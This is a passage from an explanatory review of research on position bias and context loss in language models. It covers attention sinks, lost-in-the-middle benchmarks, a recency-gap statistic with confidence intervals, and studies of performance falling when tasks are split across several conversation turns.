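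Later methods mostly work inside the network. Salvatore and colleagues list several, including rescaling RoPE, correcting attention weights for position, and training models to depend less on position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was generally more severe in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and almost absent when models wrote a long chain of reasoning before answering.

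Reasoning plausibly helps because it copies relevant facts to the end of the context, where the model uses them well. Peysakhovich and Lerer had noted that sorting resembles Anthropic's advice at the time to have a model first write out the important passages. But reasoning helps this way only if the model looks for the earlier fact, and a request for a shorter final section gives it little reason to look for a rule about subsidiaries.

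### Attention sinks and gated attention

Pretraining also produces attention sinks, the large attention weights that many models give to the first token. Each layer has several attention heads, which look up information in parallel, and the weights in each head must add up to 1. When no token is useful to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, usually to the first token.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, found that the training objective can create the sink. They trained a network of about one million parameters to look up a value in a sequence of 96 tokens. The network put 4.9 percent of its attention on the first token when it was trained only on the final answer, and 31.6 percent when it also had to predict the next token at every position. An even spread would have given the first token about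 1 percent.

Accuracy on the lookup task was about the same in both cases, at 32 and 33 percent. This is weak evidence that sinks are harmless, because a model that returned a random value from the sequence would have scored 25 percent. The size of the sink varied widely between runs with the full objective, from 9 to 46 percent, but stayed close to 5 percent in all three runs without that objective.

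Gated attention gives a head a way to contribute nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output Y by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

X is the current token's vector, W is a set of learned weights, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each element of Y by its own gate value. If the gate values are all near 0, the head adds almost nothing to the token's vector, whichever tokens it attended to. Unused attention weight therefore no longer has to go to a token where it does no harm.

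In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced attention to the first token, averaged across all layers, from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. In one layer, it fell from 83 to 4 percent. The average gate value was 0.116, so the gates were mostly closed. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, the first token still received 45.1 percent of attention, which suggests that the reduction depends on a head being able to shut off its output almost completely.

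Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in their small networks. Adding a gate lowered attention to the first token from 31.6 to 26.1 percent, well within the variation between runs. Their gates averaged 0.686 after a short training run, so they had not learned to close.

A smaller sink did not by itself make models much better with long inputs. On RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, models scored 79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without it at 32,000 tokens, a length they had trained on. After Qiu and colleagues extended the window to 128,000 tokens without further training, the scores at that length were 58.8 with the gate and 31.7 without it. The gate therefore improved performance after the extension. However, sinks and position bias can vary independently, and these overall scores don't show whether the gated models used early and late text more evenly.

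Sinks may even help a model use all of its input. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers that had strong sinks, the GPT-2 models got worse at free recall across the whole list, while running span barely changed. In the combined condition, the U-shape disappeared because recall of the early items fell. Sinks are also unlikely to be the initial cause of a prompt's fading influence. In Xiang's tests, the faster fading had set in by training step 512, but the first token still received at most 0.3 percent of attention at step 1,000.

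### Instruction tuning and preference training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on instructions paired with good replies, which is called instruction tuning. They then often use preference training, in which people or other models compare replies and the model being trained learns to produce the kind they rate higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements and scores the replies.

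Both stages could strengthen recency bias, because the training often grades the reply to the final message. Suppose a grader compares two versions of the client report and prefers the one with the better final section, without checking whether either includes the subsidiary. The training then rewards the model for handling the latest request without penalizing it for breaking the rule about the subsidiary. This hypothesis is reasonable, but there appears to be no direct test of it, and the closest comparisons suggest the opposite.

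Liu and colleagues compared MPT-30B before and after instruction tuning. Both versions had a U-shaped accuracy curve, but the gap between the best and worst positions fell from nearly 10 percentage points to around 4. Instruction tuning and RLHF together slightly reduced the bias in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter version. In summarisation, *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) also found stronger position bias in the base versions of Llama 2 than in the chat versions.

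Those tests used documents, so the model had no earlier instruction to drop. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) studied conversations and found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B gave the system prompt a larger share of its attention than the base version did, although that share still declined over the conversation. A larger share of attention does not guarantee that a model obeys the prompt, and all these models date from 2023.

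Some evidence is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't test it. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's early RLHF models often lost track of the opening instruction after a few turns. Meta responded with Ghost Attention, which trains the model on conversations where the instruction appears only at the start but the replies follow it throughout. This shows that training can teach a model to keep following an instruction, but not that RLHF caused the original problem, which the base model may also have had. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) presents cases in which attention falls mainly on the latest instruction, but it doesn't compare models before and after tuning.

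*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) showed, for a simplified form of attention, that training a model to answer without examples can make it worse at learning from examples in its context if the training changes all the attention weights. The model kept this ability when training changed only the value weights, which determine the content that attention passes on, and not the query and key weights, which determine how much attention each part of the context gets. By analogy, training on replies that need only the last message might weaken a model's use of earlier ones.

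*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models also favour answers in certain positions in a list of options, and warns that RLHF could pass this preference on to the models they train. But in *Writing-Zero* (2025), reinforcement learning reduced a position preference. A model trained to judge pairs of replies at first favoured the second one, then moved close to an even split.

A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same conversations. Graders would judge the first copy's replies only on how well they handled the last message, and the second copy's replies also on whether they followed every earlier instruction that still applied. If the hypothesis is right, the first copy should violate more of the earlier instructions than either the second copy or the base model.

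## Measuring how position changes what a model uses

A model's design and training can both favour certain positions in the input, but only testing its answers can show whether this causes mistakes. The standard test repeats a question with the same evidence at different positions in the input, then plots accuracy against that position. A flat line means position makes no difference to accuracy. A line that rises toward the end of the input indicates recency bias, a line that falls indicates primacy bias, and a U shape indicates both.

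### The 2023 experiments

Liu and colleagues designed two tasks that set the pattern for later work. The first used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a Wikipedia paragraph. Each model received a question with 10, 20 or 30 passages of up to 100 tokens, and only one passage contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search system found that did not contain it. A reply counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it.

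The researchers also tested the models with no passages, which shows what they already knew, and with only the right passage. These are the results, in percent, for 20 passages:

| Model | No passages | Right passage only | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
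| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 percentage points when the right passage moved from first to tenth place, leaving it below its score with no passages. With this many questions, each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so chance cannot explain the drop. Adding other passages affected Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct much more than moving the right passage did. Even with the right passage in the best position, Claude-1.3 scored 16 points lower than with that passage alone, while its scores at the best and worst positions differed by only 4 points.

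The models might have treated the search results as ranked by relevance, so Liu and colleagues shuffled the other passages and stated in the prompt that the order was random. The U-shape remained. It also appeared in GPT-4, which was more accurate overall. A larger context window did not help when the input already fitted in the smaller one. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored within 0.3 points of the standard version at every position.

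In the second task, the input was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, with almost no meaning. The model was given one identifier and had to return its partner, which requires only an exact match. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every length, but with 300 pairs, the accuracy of the larger-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent when the pair was in the worst position.

### The recency gap

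Liu and colleagues proposed judging a model by the difference between its best and worst positions, which does not show which end the model favours. In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues used a signed number instead, which they call the recency gap:

recency gap = mean recall in the last quarter of the input − mean recall in the first quarter

Recall here is the share of questions the model answers correctly. A positive gap means the model has higher recall when the evidence is near the end.

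Suppose a tester puts the answer in the first quarter of the input for 200 questions and in the last quarter for 200 others. The model gets 130 of the early ones right (65 percent) and 156 of the late ones (78 percent), so the recency gap is +13 points. Another 400 questions would give a slightly different result, so the tester also needs a range. Rizwan and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval, which for a proportion p from n trials is

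(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. This gives 58.2 to 71.3 percent for the early questions and 71.8 to 83.2 percent for the late ones. A common way to get a range for the difference, Newcombe's method, combines the distances between each score and the ends of its interval. The lower limit is 13 − √(6.2² + 6.3²), or 4.2 points, and the upper limit is 13 + √(5.2² + 6.8²), or 21.6 points. The whole range is above zero, so the tester has good evidence of a recency bias, but its size remains quite uncertain.

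With 50 questions at each end, similar scores would not be enough to show that position matters. If the model got 32 early and 39 late questions right, the gap would be +14 points, but the uncertainty range would be −4 to +31, which includes zero. A tester who uses the same questions at both ends, as Liu and colleagues did, should compare the results question by question, which usually gives a narrower range.

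The recency gap doesn't measure accuracy in the middle of the input. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo results above, accuracy averages 66.5 percent at the two positions in the first quarter and is 63.2 percent at the one position in the last quarter. The gap is only −3.3 points even though accuracy varied by 22 points across the input, so a tester also needs the full curve.

### A reversed gap in small models

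Rizwan and colleagues tried the measure on four models of about one million parameters each. Two were the networks from their attention-sink tests, one with ordinary attention and one with a gate. The third was a hybrid based on Kimi K3, an open model with a million-token window. Three of every four layers in the hybrid used linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size store. The fourth was the same hybrid with attention residuals, which let each layer adjust how much it takes from earlier groups of layers.

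All four learned the same lookup task as in those tests, on sequences of 96 tokens, and the researchers then tested them on sequences of up to 768. Both hybrids scored about 6 percent, below the 8.3 percent expected from random guessing, so their recency gaps can't be interpreted. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the low scores to having left out a correction step from Kimi K3's design.

At 96 tokens, the other two models did better when the answer was near the beginning. The gap was −10.9 points with ordinary attention and −15.9 with the gate. At 768 tokens, eight times the training length, the gaps were +15.2 and +0.2.

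The evidence for this reversal is suggestive at best. The researchers trained each model three times, and the standard deviations across runs (16.5 and 13.4 points) were about as large as the negative gaps themselves. At 768 tokens, the model with ordinary attention got 26.3 percent right overall, hardly more than the 25 percent it would get by returning any value in the sequence.

The study also concludes that attention sinks and position bias are independent, but its evidence doesn't establish this. At 768 tokens, the gated model put 10.3 percent of its attention on the first token, compared with 12.6 percent for the ordinary model. But its accuracy rose more steeply, from about 22 percent for answers in the first tenth of the input to 50 percent in the last tenth, compared with 21 to 42 percent for the ordinary model. The recency gaps, which were measured on a separate sample of sequences,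 show the opposite pattern, with almost no bias in the gated model. This disagreement between two samples from the same models suggests that the differences are mostly noise. The study does give a good reason to measure sinks and position bias separately.

Firmer results at the length of current context windows would be expensive. Rizwan and colleagues have planned a test of Kimi K3 itself. They will count a gap within 5 points of zero as even reading and a gap beyond 15 points as uneven. They need 2,156 inputs of a million tokens each to measure accuracy to within 7 points at each of eleven positions. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens (Küstür, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*), so the same test on it would cost about $21,600. A margin of 3 points would raise the cost to more than $117,000.

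### As the window fills

Some later studies found no lost-in-the-middle pattern. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that input lengths varied greatly between studies. Liu and colleagues had used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while a study that did not find the pattern had used around 100,000. Veseli and colleagues suggested measuring input length as a share of the model's context window.

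They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed short logic puzzles at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6 and 100 percent of the window. From the accuracy at each place, they calculated three scores:

- Primacy is accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle.
- Recency is accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle.
- Lost-in-the-middle intensity is the sum of primacy and recency if both are positive, and zero otherwise.

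If a model scores 80 percent at the start, 70 in the middle and 85 at the end, its primacy is 10, its recency 15 and its lost-in-the-middle intensity 25. If accuracy at the start then drops to 68 percent, the intensity falls to zero, even though the model has become less accurate.

Results were similar across the six models. The lost-in-the-middle pattern was strongest when inputs filled up to half the context window. Beyond that, accuracy for evidence at the start dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for evidence at the end stayed high. With a full window, accuracy generally increased the closer the evidence was to the end. This could explain the earlier disagreement, because a test only for a U-shaped curve would miss the effect of position once evidence at the start had lost its advantage.

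The role of window size is less clear. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the U-shape from the short texts that make up most of their training. If so, the change would depend on the lengths a model saw in training, which may be much shorter than its window. Two other results fit this explanation. Rizwan and colleagues' small models, which had no fixed window, seemed to switch from favouring the start to favouring the end when the input exceeded their training length. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, a model that reads its input in both directions. Its scores at the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points within its training length of 2,048 tokens, and the U-shape appeared only in longer inputs.

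Veseli and colleagues did not test million-token windows. If the pattern holds for them, the model would probably use the analyst's opening message, because the client report fills little of the window. An agent that has collected hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool results would be more likely to neglect the start of its context.

### Asking before or after the evidence

Most of these tests put the question last. Because of the causal mask, the model's processing of the evidence then can't depend on the question. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the evidence. In the task with random identifiers, every model became almost perfect, including the one that had fallen to 45.6 percent. With Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose slightly when the right passage came first and fell slightly otherwise. Placing the question before the evidence as well evidently helps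 a model find an exact match, but does much less to help it identify which of 20 similar passages answers a question.

Putting the question only at the beginning can hurt performance. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee found that models scored over 14 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions when the context came before the question and options than when it came after. They traced the difference to the causal mask, which prevents the options from drawing on context that comes after them.

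The timing of the question can also affect how a model weighs evidence, even when it finds that evidence easily. People who judge a series of arguments sometimes give too much weight to the first ones and sometimes to the last, which may depend on whether they update their opinion as they go or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, tested whether the same is true of language models. Many models showed the opposite biases to people, and the biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. This matters most when a model judges items whose order should make no difference, such as job applications it has to rank.

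In a conversation, standing instructions nearly always come before the requests they apply to, so the network processes the rule about the subsidiary without any information about the later request for a shorter final section.

### Finding one fact and combining several

The simplest position test is the needle in a haystack, where a tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. A model can pass by matching a few words, but most real work requires it to connect facts.

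Veseli and colleagues compared retrieval and reasoning by asking two true-or-false questions about each puzzle. One puzzle states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states. The reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to infer from both statements. Accuracy was about 10 points lower for reasoning, and position affected both in much the same way.

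Models answered a reasoning question correctly only 35 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the model, when they got the matching retrieval question wrong, which is no better than guessing. Their accuracy was 72 to 82 percent when they got the retrieval question right, and position then made much less difference. Veseli and colleagues conclude that position affects reasoning largely because it affects whether the model finds the facts.

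That conclusion is plausible, although both questions may have been easier on some puzzles than on others. The researchers tried to prevent this by making the puzzles in each set equally complex. Lucky guesses probably make the link look weaker than it is, because a model that never found the fact would still get about half of the true-or-false questions right by guessing.

In these puzzles, all the relevant statements were in one place. Multi-hop questions instead require the model to combine facts from separate parts of the input. If it finds each of two facts 80 percent of the time, independently, it finds both only 64 percent of the time. Earlier research suggests that accuracy also falls steadily as the facts move apart, according to *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026).

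Shared wording causes a different problem. Bajaj and colleagues gave models several overlapping sequences, then repeated a short cue from one of them. The models were worst at continuing sequences from the middle of the prompt. This was true of both transformers and state-space models, which carry earlier text forward in a compressed form.

In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (2025) argue that a model can accept a long input without using it well. Their Stanford leaderboard combines single-fact, multi-hop and multiple-choice questions with summarization tasks and a test called MRCR, often with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

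### What current models can do

Multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) uses a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about tapirs. The model must then reproduce one particular reply, such as the third poem. The eight-needle version has eight such replies, so the model must distinguish the requested poem from seven others on the same subject.

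Models improved quickly on this test during 2026. CodingFleet, which sells AI coding tools, collected the scores of several models from earlier in the year. Küstür gives those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the software developer Simon Willison reports the same figures for Astra. All scores are percentages:

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
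| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not given | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not given | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 96.3 |

Differences of a few points may be noise. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 83.1 percent on inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and 87.5 percent on inputs twice as long.

GPT-6 Astra has largely overcome the failure that Liu and colleagues found. In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo often missed the one useful passage in about 3,000 tokens, whereas Astra almost always picks the right one of eight similar replies in an input hundreds of times longer. Astra's scores are averages over positions, but they are high enough to limit how large any position bias could be. If the requested replies are spread evenly through the input and all of Astra's lost points fall in one quarter of it, Astra would still score about 85 percent in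 that quarter. Its recency gap could therefore be at most about 15 points in either direction. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Astra's score is perfect, so there is no gap.

Connecting facts over the same distance is harder. GraphWalks, another long-context test, fills the input with a list of links between points in a network. In one version, the model must name every point that links to a given point, and each link is a separate lookup. In another, it must follow links outward from a starting point, so each lookup depends on the one before. The website Agentpedia reports scores from Anthropic's (2026) June system card. With a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 for collecting links and 79.4 for following them. At 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1 for following links. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 for following links at 256,000 tokens and 68.1 at a million.

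Leading models can therefore find almost anything in a very long input when asked, but they still make more mistakes when they have to link many distant facts. Better retrieval also does not guarantee that a model will weigh evidence fairly, since Cekinmez and colleagues found stronger order effects in newer models.

### Finding a rule and following it

In nearly all these tests, the last message tells the model what to look for. MRCR resembles a conversation, but its final request identifies the earlier reply the model must return. The required output is also usually short. A model can get a perfect score without having to apply an early instruction that nobody mentions again.

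To revise the client report correctly, the model must recognise without a reminder that the rule about the subsidiary is relevant, then follow it throughout the draft. One sentence about the subsidiary on the last page is enough to break the rule.

Models with high retrieval scores are still not dependable at whole pieces of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Context loss is one of many possible reasons.

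Testing how position affects standing instructions would need a different design from the retrieval tests. The tester would put the exclusion rule at the start, middle or end of the same long transcript, always ask for a shorter final section, and check the whole draft for the subsidiary. In a separate copy of each transcript, the tester would ask which subsidiary the analyst had excluded. If the model names the right one but still includes it in the draft, it can find the rule when asked but failed to apply it.

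## Tasks specified over several messages

Most position tests give the model a whole task in one input. In conversation, people often start with a rough request and add details later, so the model has to combine information from several messages, with its own replies in between. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this lowers performance by giving models the same tasks in a single message and spread over several.

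### Splitting one instruction into pieces

The method, called sharding, starts with a complete instruction from an existing benchmark. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take to have 60. Eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a gain of 12, so the answer is 60/12, or 5 hours. A model that misses the melting divides 60 by 20 and answers 3 hours.

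In the sharded version, the user gives the same information in five messages:

1. When will Jay be ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with Jay's sister.
3. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. The target is 60.
5. Two snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, 3 hours is a reasonable answer. The fifth makes it wrong, and the model has to redo the calculation.

The researchers used GPT-4o to draft the splits, then checked and edited them by hand. The first piece always gives the overall goal, and the others have to make sense in any order. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. At each turn it picks the piece that best fits the conversation, rewords it, and reveals only that piece. The model under test gets no warning that more details are coming.

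The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the pieces run out. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Laban and colleagues say that each conversation receives the score of its best answer. This favours the sharded version of the task, because a model that gets the whole instruction at once has only one attempt. The researchers also inspected a sample of the conversations and judged about 98 percent of them valid, despite occasional mistakes by the simulated user.

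### A fall of 39 percent

The experiment covered 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 600 instructions from six kinds of task. The models had to write Python functions, database queries and commands for software tools, solve maths problems, write captions for tables, and summarise about 20 documents with citations. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

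All 15 models did worse on all six tasks when the information came in pieces. Scores fell by 39 percent on average, and the strongest models lost about as large a share as the weakest. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. GPT-4.1's scores, out of 100, are typical:

| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
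| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

As a control, the model gets all the same reworded pieces in one message, formatted as a bulleted list. Across the 15 models, scores in this condition averaged 95 percent of those with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the fall in scores. Length doesn't explain it either, since most of the tasks fit within 8,000 tokens.

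Spreading a task over several messages did no harm when each message could be handled separately. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence German documents about equally well whether they got all the sentences at once or two per message. A model can keep its translation of the first two sentences when the next two arrive, whereas it has to revise its answer of "3 hours" when it learns about the melting.

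### Aptitude and unreliability

An average hides how much a model's results vary from one run to the next. Laban and colleagues therefore calculate two more measures from the ten scores for each instruction:

- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, or roughly how well the model does in its best runs.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between its best and worst runs.

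Suppose a model attempts ten instructions ten times each and averages 60. If it always solves six and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each of nine in six or seven of the ten runs and never solves the last one, its average can still be 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

The effect of sharding was closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16 percent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 percent, from about 24 points to about 50. For GPT-4.1, aptitude went from 82 to 71 and unreliability from 14 to 47.

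These results show that models can often still solve a sharded task if they get enough tries. They are weaker evidence that the loss of ability is small, because aptitude is a lenient measure when an answer can only be right or wrong, as in four of the six tasks. A model that solves an instruction in two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 on it, the same as a model that solves it every time. The 39 percent fall in the average is more useful for someone who has only one conversation.

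Developers can usually make a model more consistent by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. With complete instructions, a temperature of zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Outputs can still vary slightly between runs at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

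Splitting a task across even two messages made GPT-4o less reliable. On 31 fairly complex instructions, its unreliability was 19 when each instruction was given in one message, 49 when it was split into two pieces and 71 when it was split into eight.

### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues suggest that models answer too early, build on their own wrong answers, neglect the middle messages and write too much. Their evidence comes from patterns in the conversation logs. They did not change one behaviour at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

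When a request was incomplete, these models mostly guessed instead of asking for details. In four of the six tasks, they usually attempted a full answer in their first reply. Timing varied more in the programming and maths tasks, where conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Some of that gap could reflect differences between the instructions, since models may guess sooner on some kinds of problem.

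Once a model had guessed, its later answers tended to get longer. When instructions were split across several messages, final answers were 20 to 300 percent longer than when the model received the complete instructions at once. Even correct Python functions were 27 percent longer, which suggests that they contained code left over from earlier guesses.

Longer replies were also associated with lower scores in five of the six tasks. For Python functions, the 20% of conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3, and the 20% with the longest scored 42.5. The comparison is between runs of the same model on the same instruction, so difficulty can't explain the gap. But conversations that are already going wrong may produce longer replies.

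Laban and colleagues think that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered an opening question about calories by describing four pastries the user had never mentioned. By the end, it gave the calories for only one of the user's products instead of the total the user wanted.

### Neglect of the middle messages

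The evidence on the middle messages comes from the summary task. The user supplies more documents with each message, and the model updates its summary each time. Because the summaries cite their sources, Laban and colleagues could count how many citations went to documents from each message. After two messages the split was even, at 48 and 49 percent. After eight, it looked like this:

| Message that supplied the document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
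|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations (percent) | 13 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 20 |

The other 5 percent of citations were to documents that didn't exist. The researchers had assigned documents to messages at random, so a model with no bias would have taken about 12 percent of its citations from each message. Laban and colleagues describe the result as overadjustment to the first and last messages and compare it to the lost-in-the-middle pattern in single inputs. But the last message got well over its even share, while the first got barely more. These are averages over all 15 models, and the effect was usually weaker in the better ones.

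The same task included a standing instruction, much like those in the client report, to keep each summary within 300 words. Models mostly kept to the limit when they got everything in one message but often exceeded it when the task was spread over several. Laban and colleagues cut the overlong summaries to 300 words before scoring them, so the 39 percent fall does not count this failure.

### Holding on to earlier answers

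Recency bias can't be the whole explanation. In the snowball problem as listed above, the melting comes in the last message, so recency bias should make a model more likely to account for it. A model that still answers 3 hours is sticking to its earlier calculation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this by replacing one of the model's replies in a finished sharded conversation with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model continue from there with the same user messages. They did this for every earlier reply in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 151 of them (64 percent), at least one of these replacements improved the final score. The distance between the replaced reply and the final message made almost no difference (correlation of −0.005).

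Some of these improvements were luck, because a model can give a different answer when it tries again. Li and colleagues retested 60 of the largest effects twice, and only 43 came out the same way each time. For one model, Qwen3-14B, they also compared each edited conversation with a rerun that left the reply in place. Blanking the reply still raised scores by an average of 8 points out of 100, so removing the model's own words accounted for some of the improvement.

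A cruder fix, blanking all the earlier replies, raised scores by only 2.7 points across nearly 3,000 conversations. Scores rose 22 points on tool commands but fell 13 points on Python functions, probably because a model revising a program needs the code it has already written. On tasks with right or wrong answers, blanking turned 51 percent of failures into successes and 15 percent of successes into failures.

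In the client report, the first draft that brings back the subsidiary becomes part of the context for every later draft. If the analyst doesn't notice, the model's own text serves as a precedent for including the subsidiary, and that text is more recent than the rule against it.

### Restating and restarting

One remedy is to repeat what the model may have missed. Laban and colleagues tested two ways with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. In one, every new message also repeated all the earlier ones. In the other, a final message told the model that its previous answers were wrong and listed all the requirements again.

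| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The recap did better than constant repetition, but scores were still 14 to 18 points lower than when the model got the same pieces with no conversation before them. This is surprising because the final message contains everything the model needs and is also the most recent.

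The recap compares even worse with a fresh start if the best answer in each conversation counts here too. By that measure, GPT-4o-mini had already solved 50.4 percent of the tasks before the recap, and the recap solved another 16.1 percent, or about a third of the tasks the model had failed. With all the pieces in one message, the model scored 84.4 percent. At most 50.4 points of that can come from tasks it had already solved, so a fresh start would have solved at least 34 percent of all tasks that the model had failed in conversation, or at least two-thirds of the failures.

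A recap is also hard to use in practice. It has to come in the last message, and nobody knows which message that is until the work is done. The user also has to realise that something is missing. An analyst who doesn't notice that the subsidiary is back has no reason to restate the rule, and one who does can just ask the model to remove the subsidiary.

Software could avoid both problems by repeating earlier messages automatically, but this closed only 31 percent of the gap between sharded and complete instructions for GPT-4o-mini, and 18 percent for GPT-4o. Warning the model did even less. A system prompt stating that details might be missing and that GPT-4o could ask for them raised its average from 59.1 to 60.2.

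Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong, and to put all their requirements in the first message. Users can save effort by asking the model to consolidate everything they have said so far into a list, then pasting it into the new conversation. The scores for tasks whose pieces were all given in one message support this advice, provided the list is complete. The model may leave out a requirement or include one of its own guesses, so the list is worth reading before pasting.

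### Is it a problem of intent?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found the same kind of fall but disputed the explanation. They argued that guessing is a rational response to an incomplete request, because developers train models to be helpful and discourage evasive replies. The problem arises when the user adds a detail without commenting on the guess. The user may mean it as a correction, but the model treats it as approval of its work so far.

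They express the idea by splitting a model's performance into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

C is the conversation, R is a response, and the sum runs over every intention I that the user might have. P(I | C) is how likely the model is to infer that intention from the conversation, and P(R | I) is how likely it is to produce the response after inferring that intention. Suppose a model infers the right task only 60 percent of the time, and does it correctly 95 percent of the time when it does infer it. If a wrong inference never leads to a correct answer, the model succeeds 57 percent of the time, and most of its failures come from inferring the wrong task.

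Their remedy adds a second model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites the user's messages as one complete request. The model that performs the task sees only that request. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. One rule is to take facts and figures only from the user and ignore the model's replies. Another is to assume that the user is dissatisfied with a solution unless they have explicitly approved it.

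Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested the mediator on programming, database, tool and maths tasks. The average scores were:

| Model | Complete instruction | One piece per message | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The 91.1 for GPT-5.2 is the average of its four task scores. The paper prints 92.7.)

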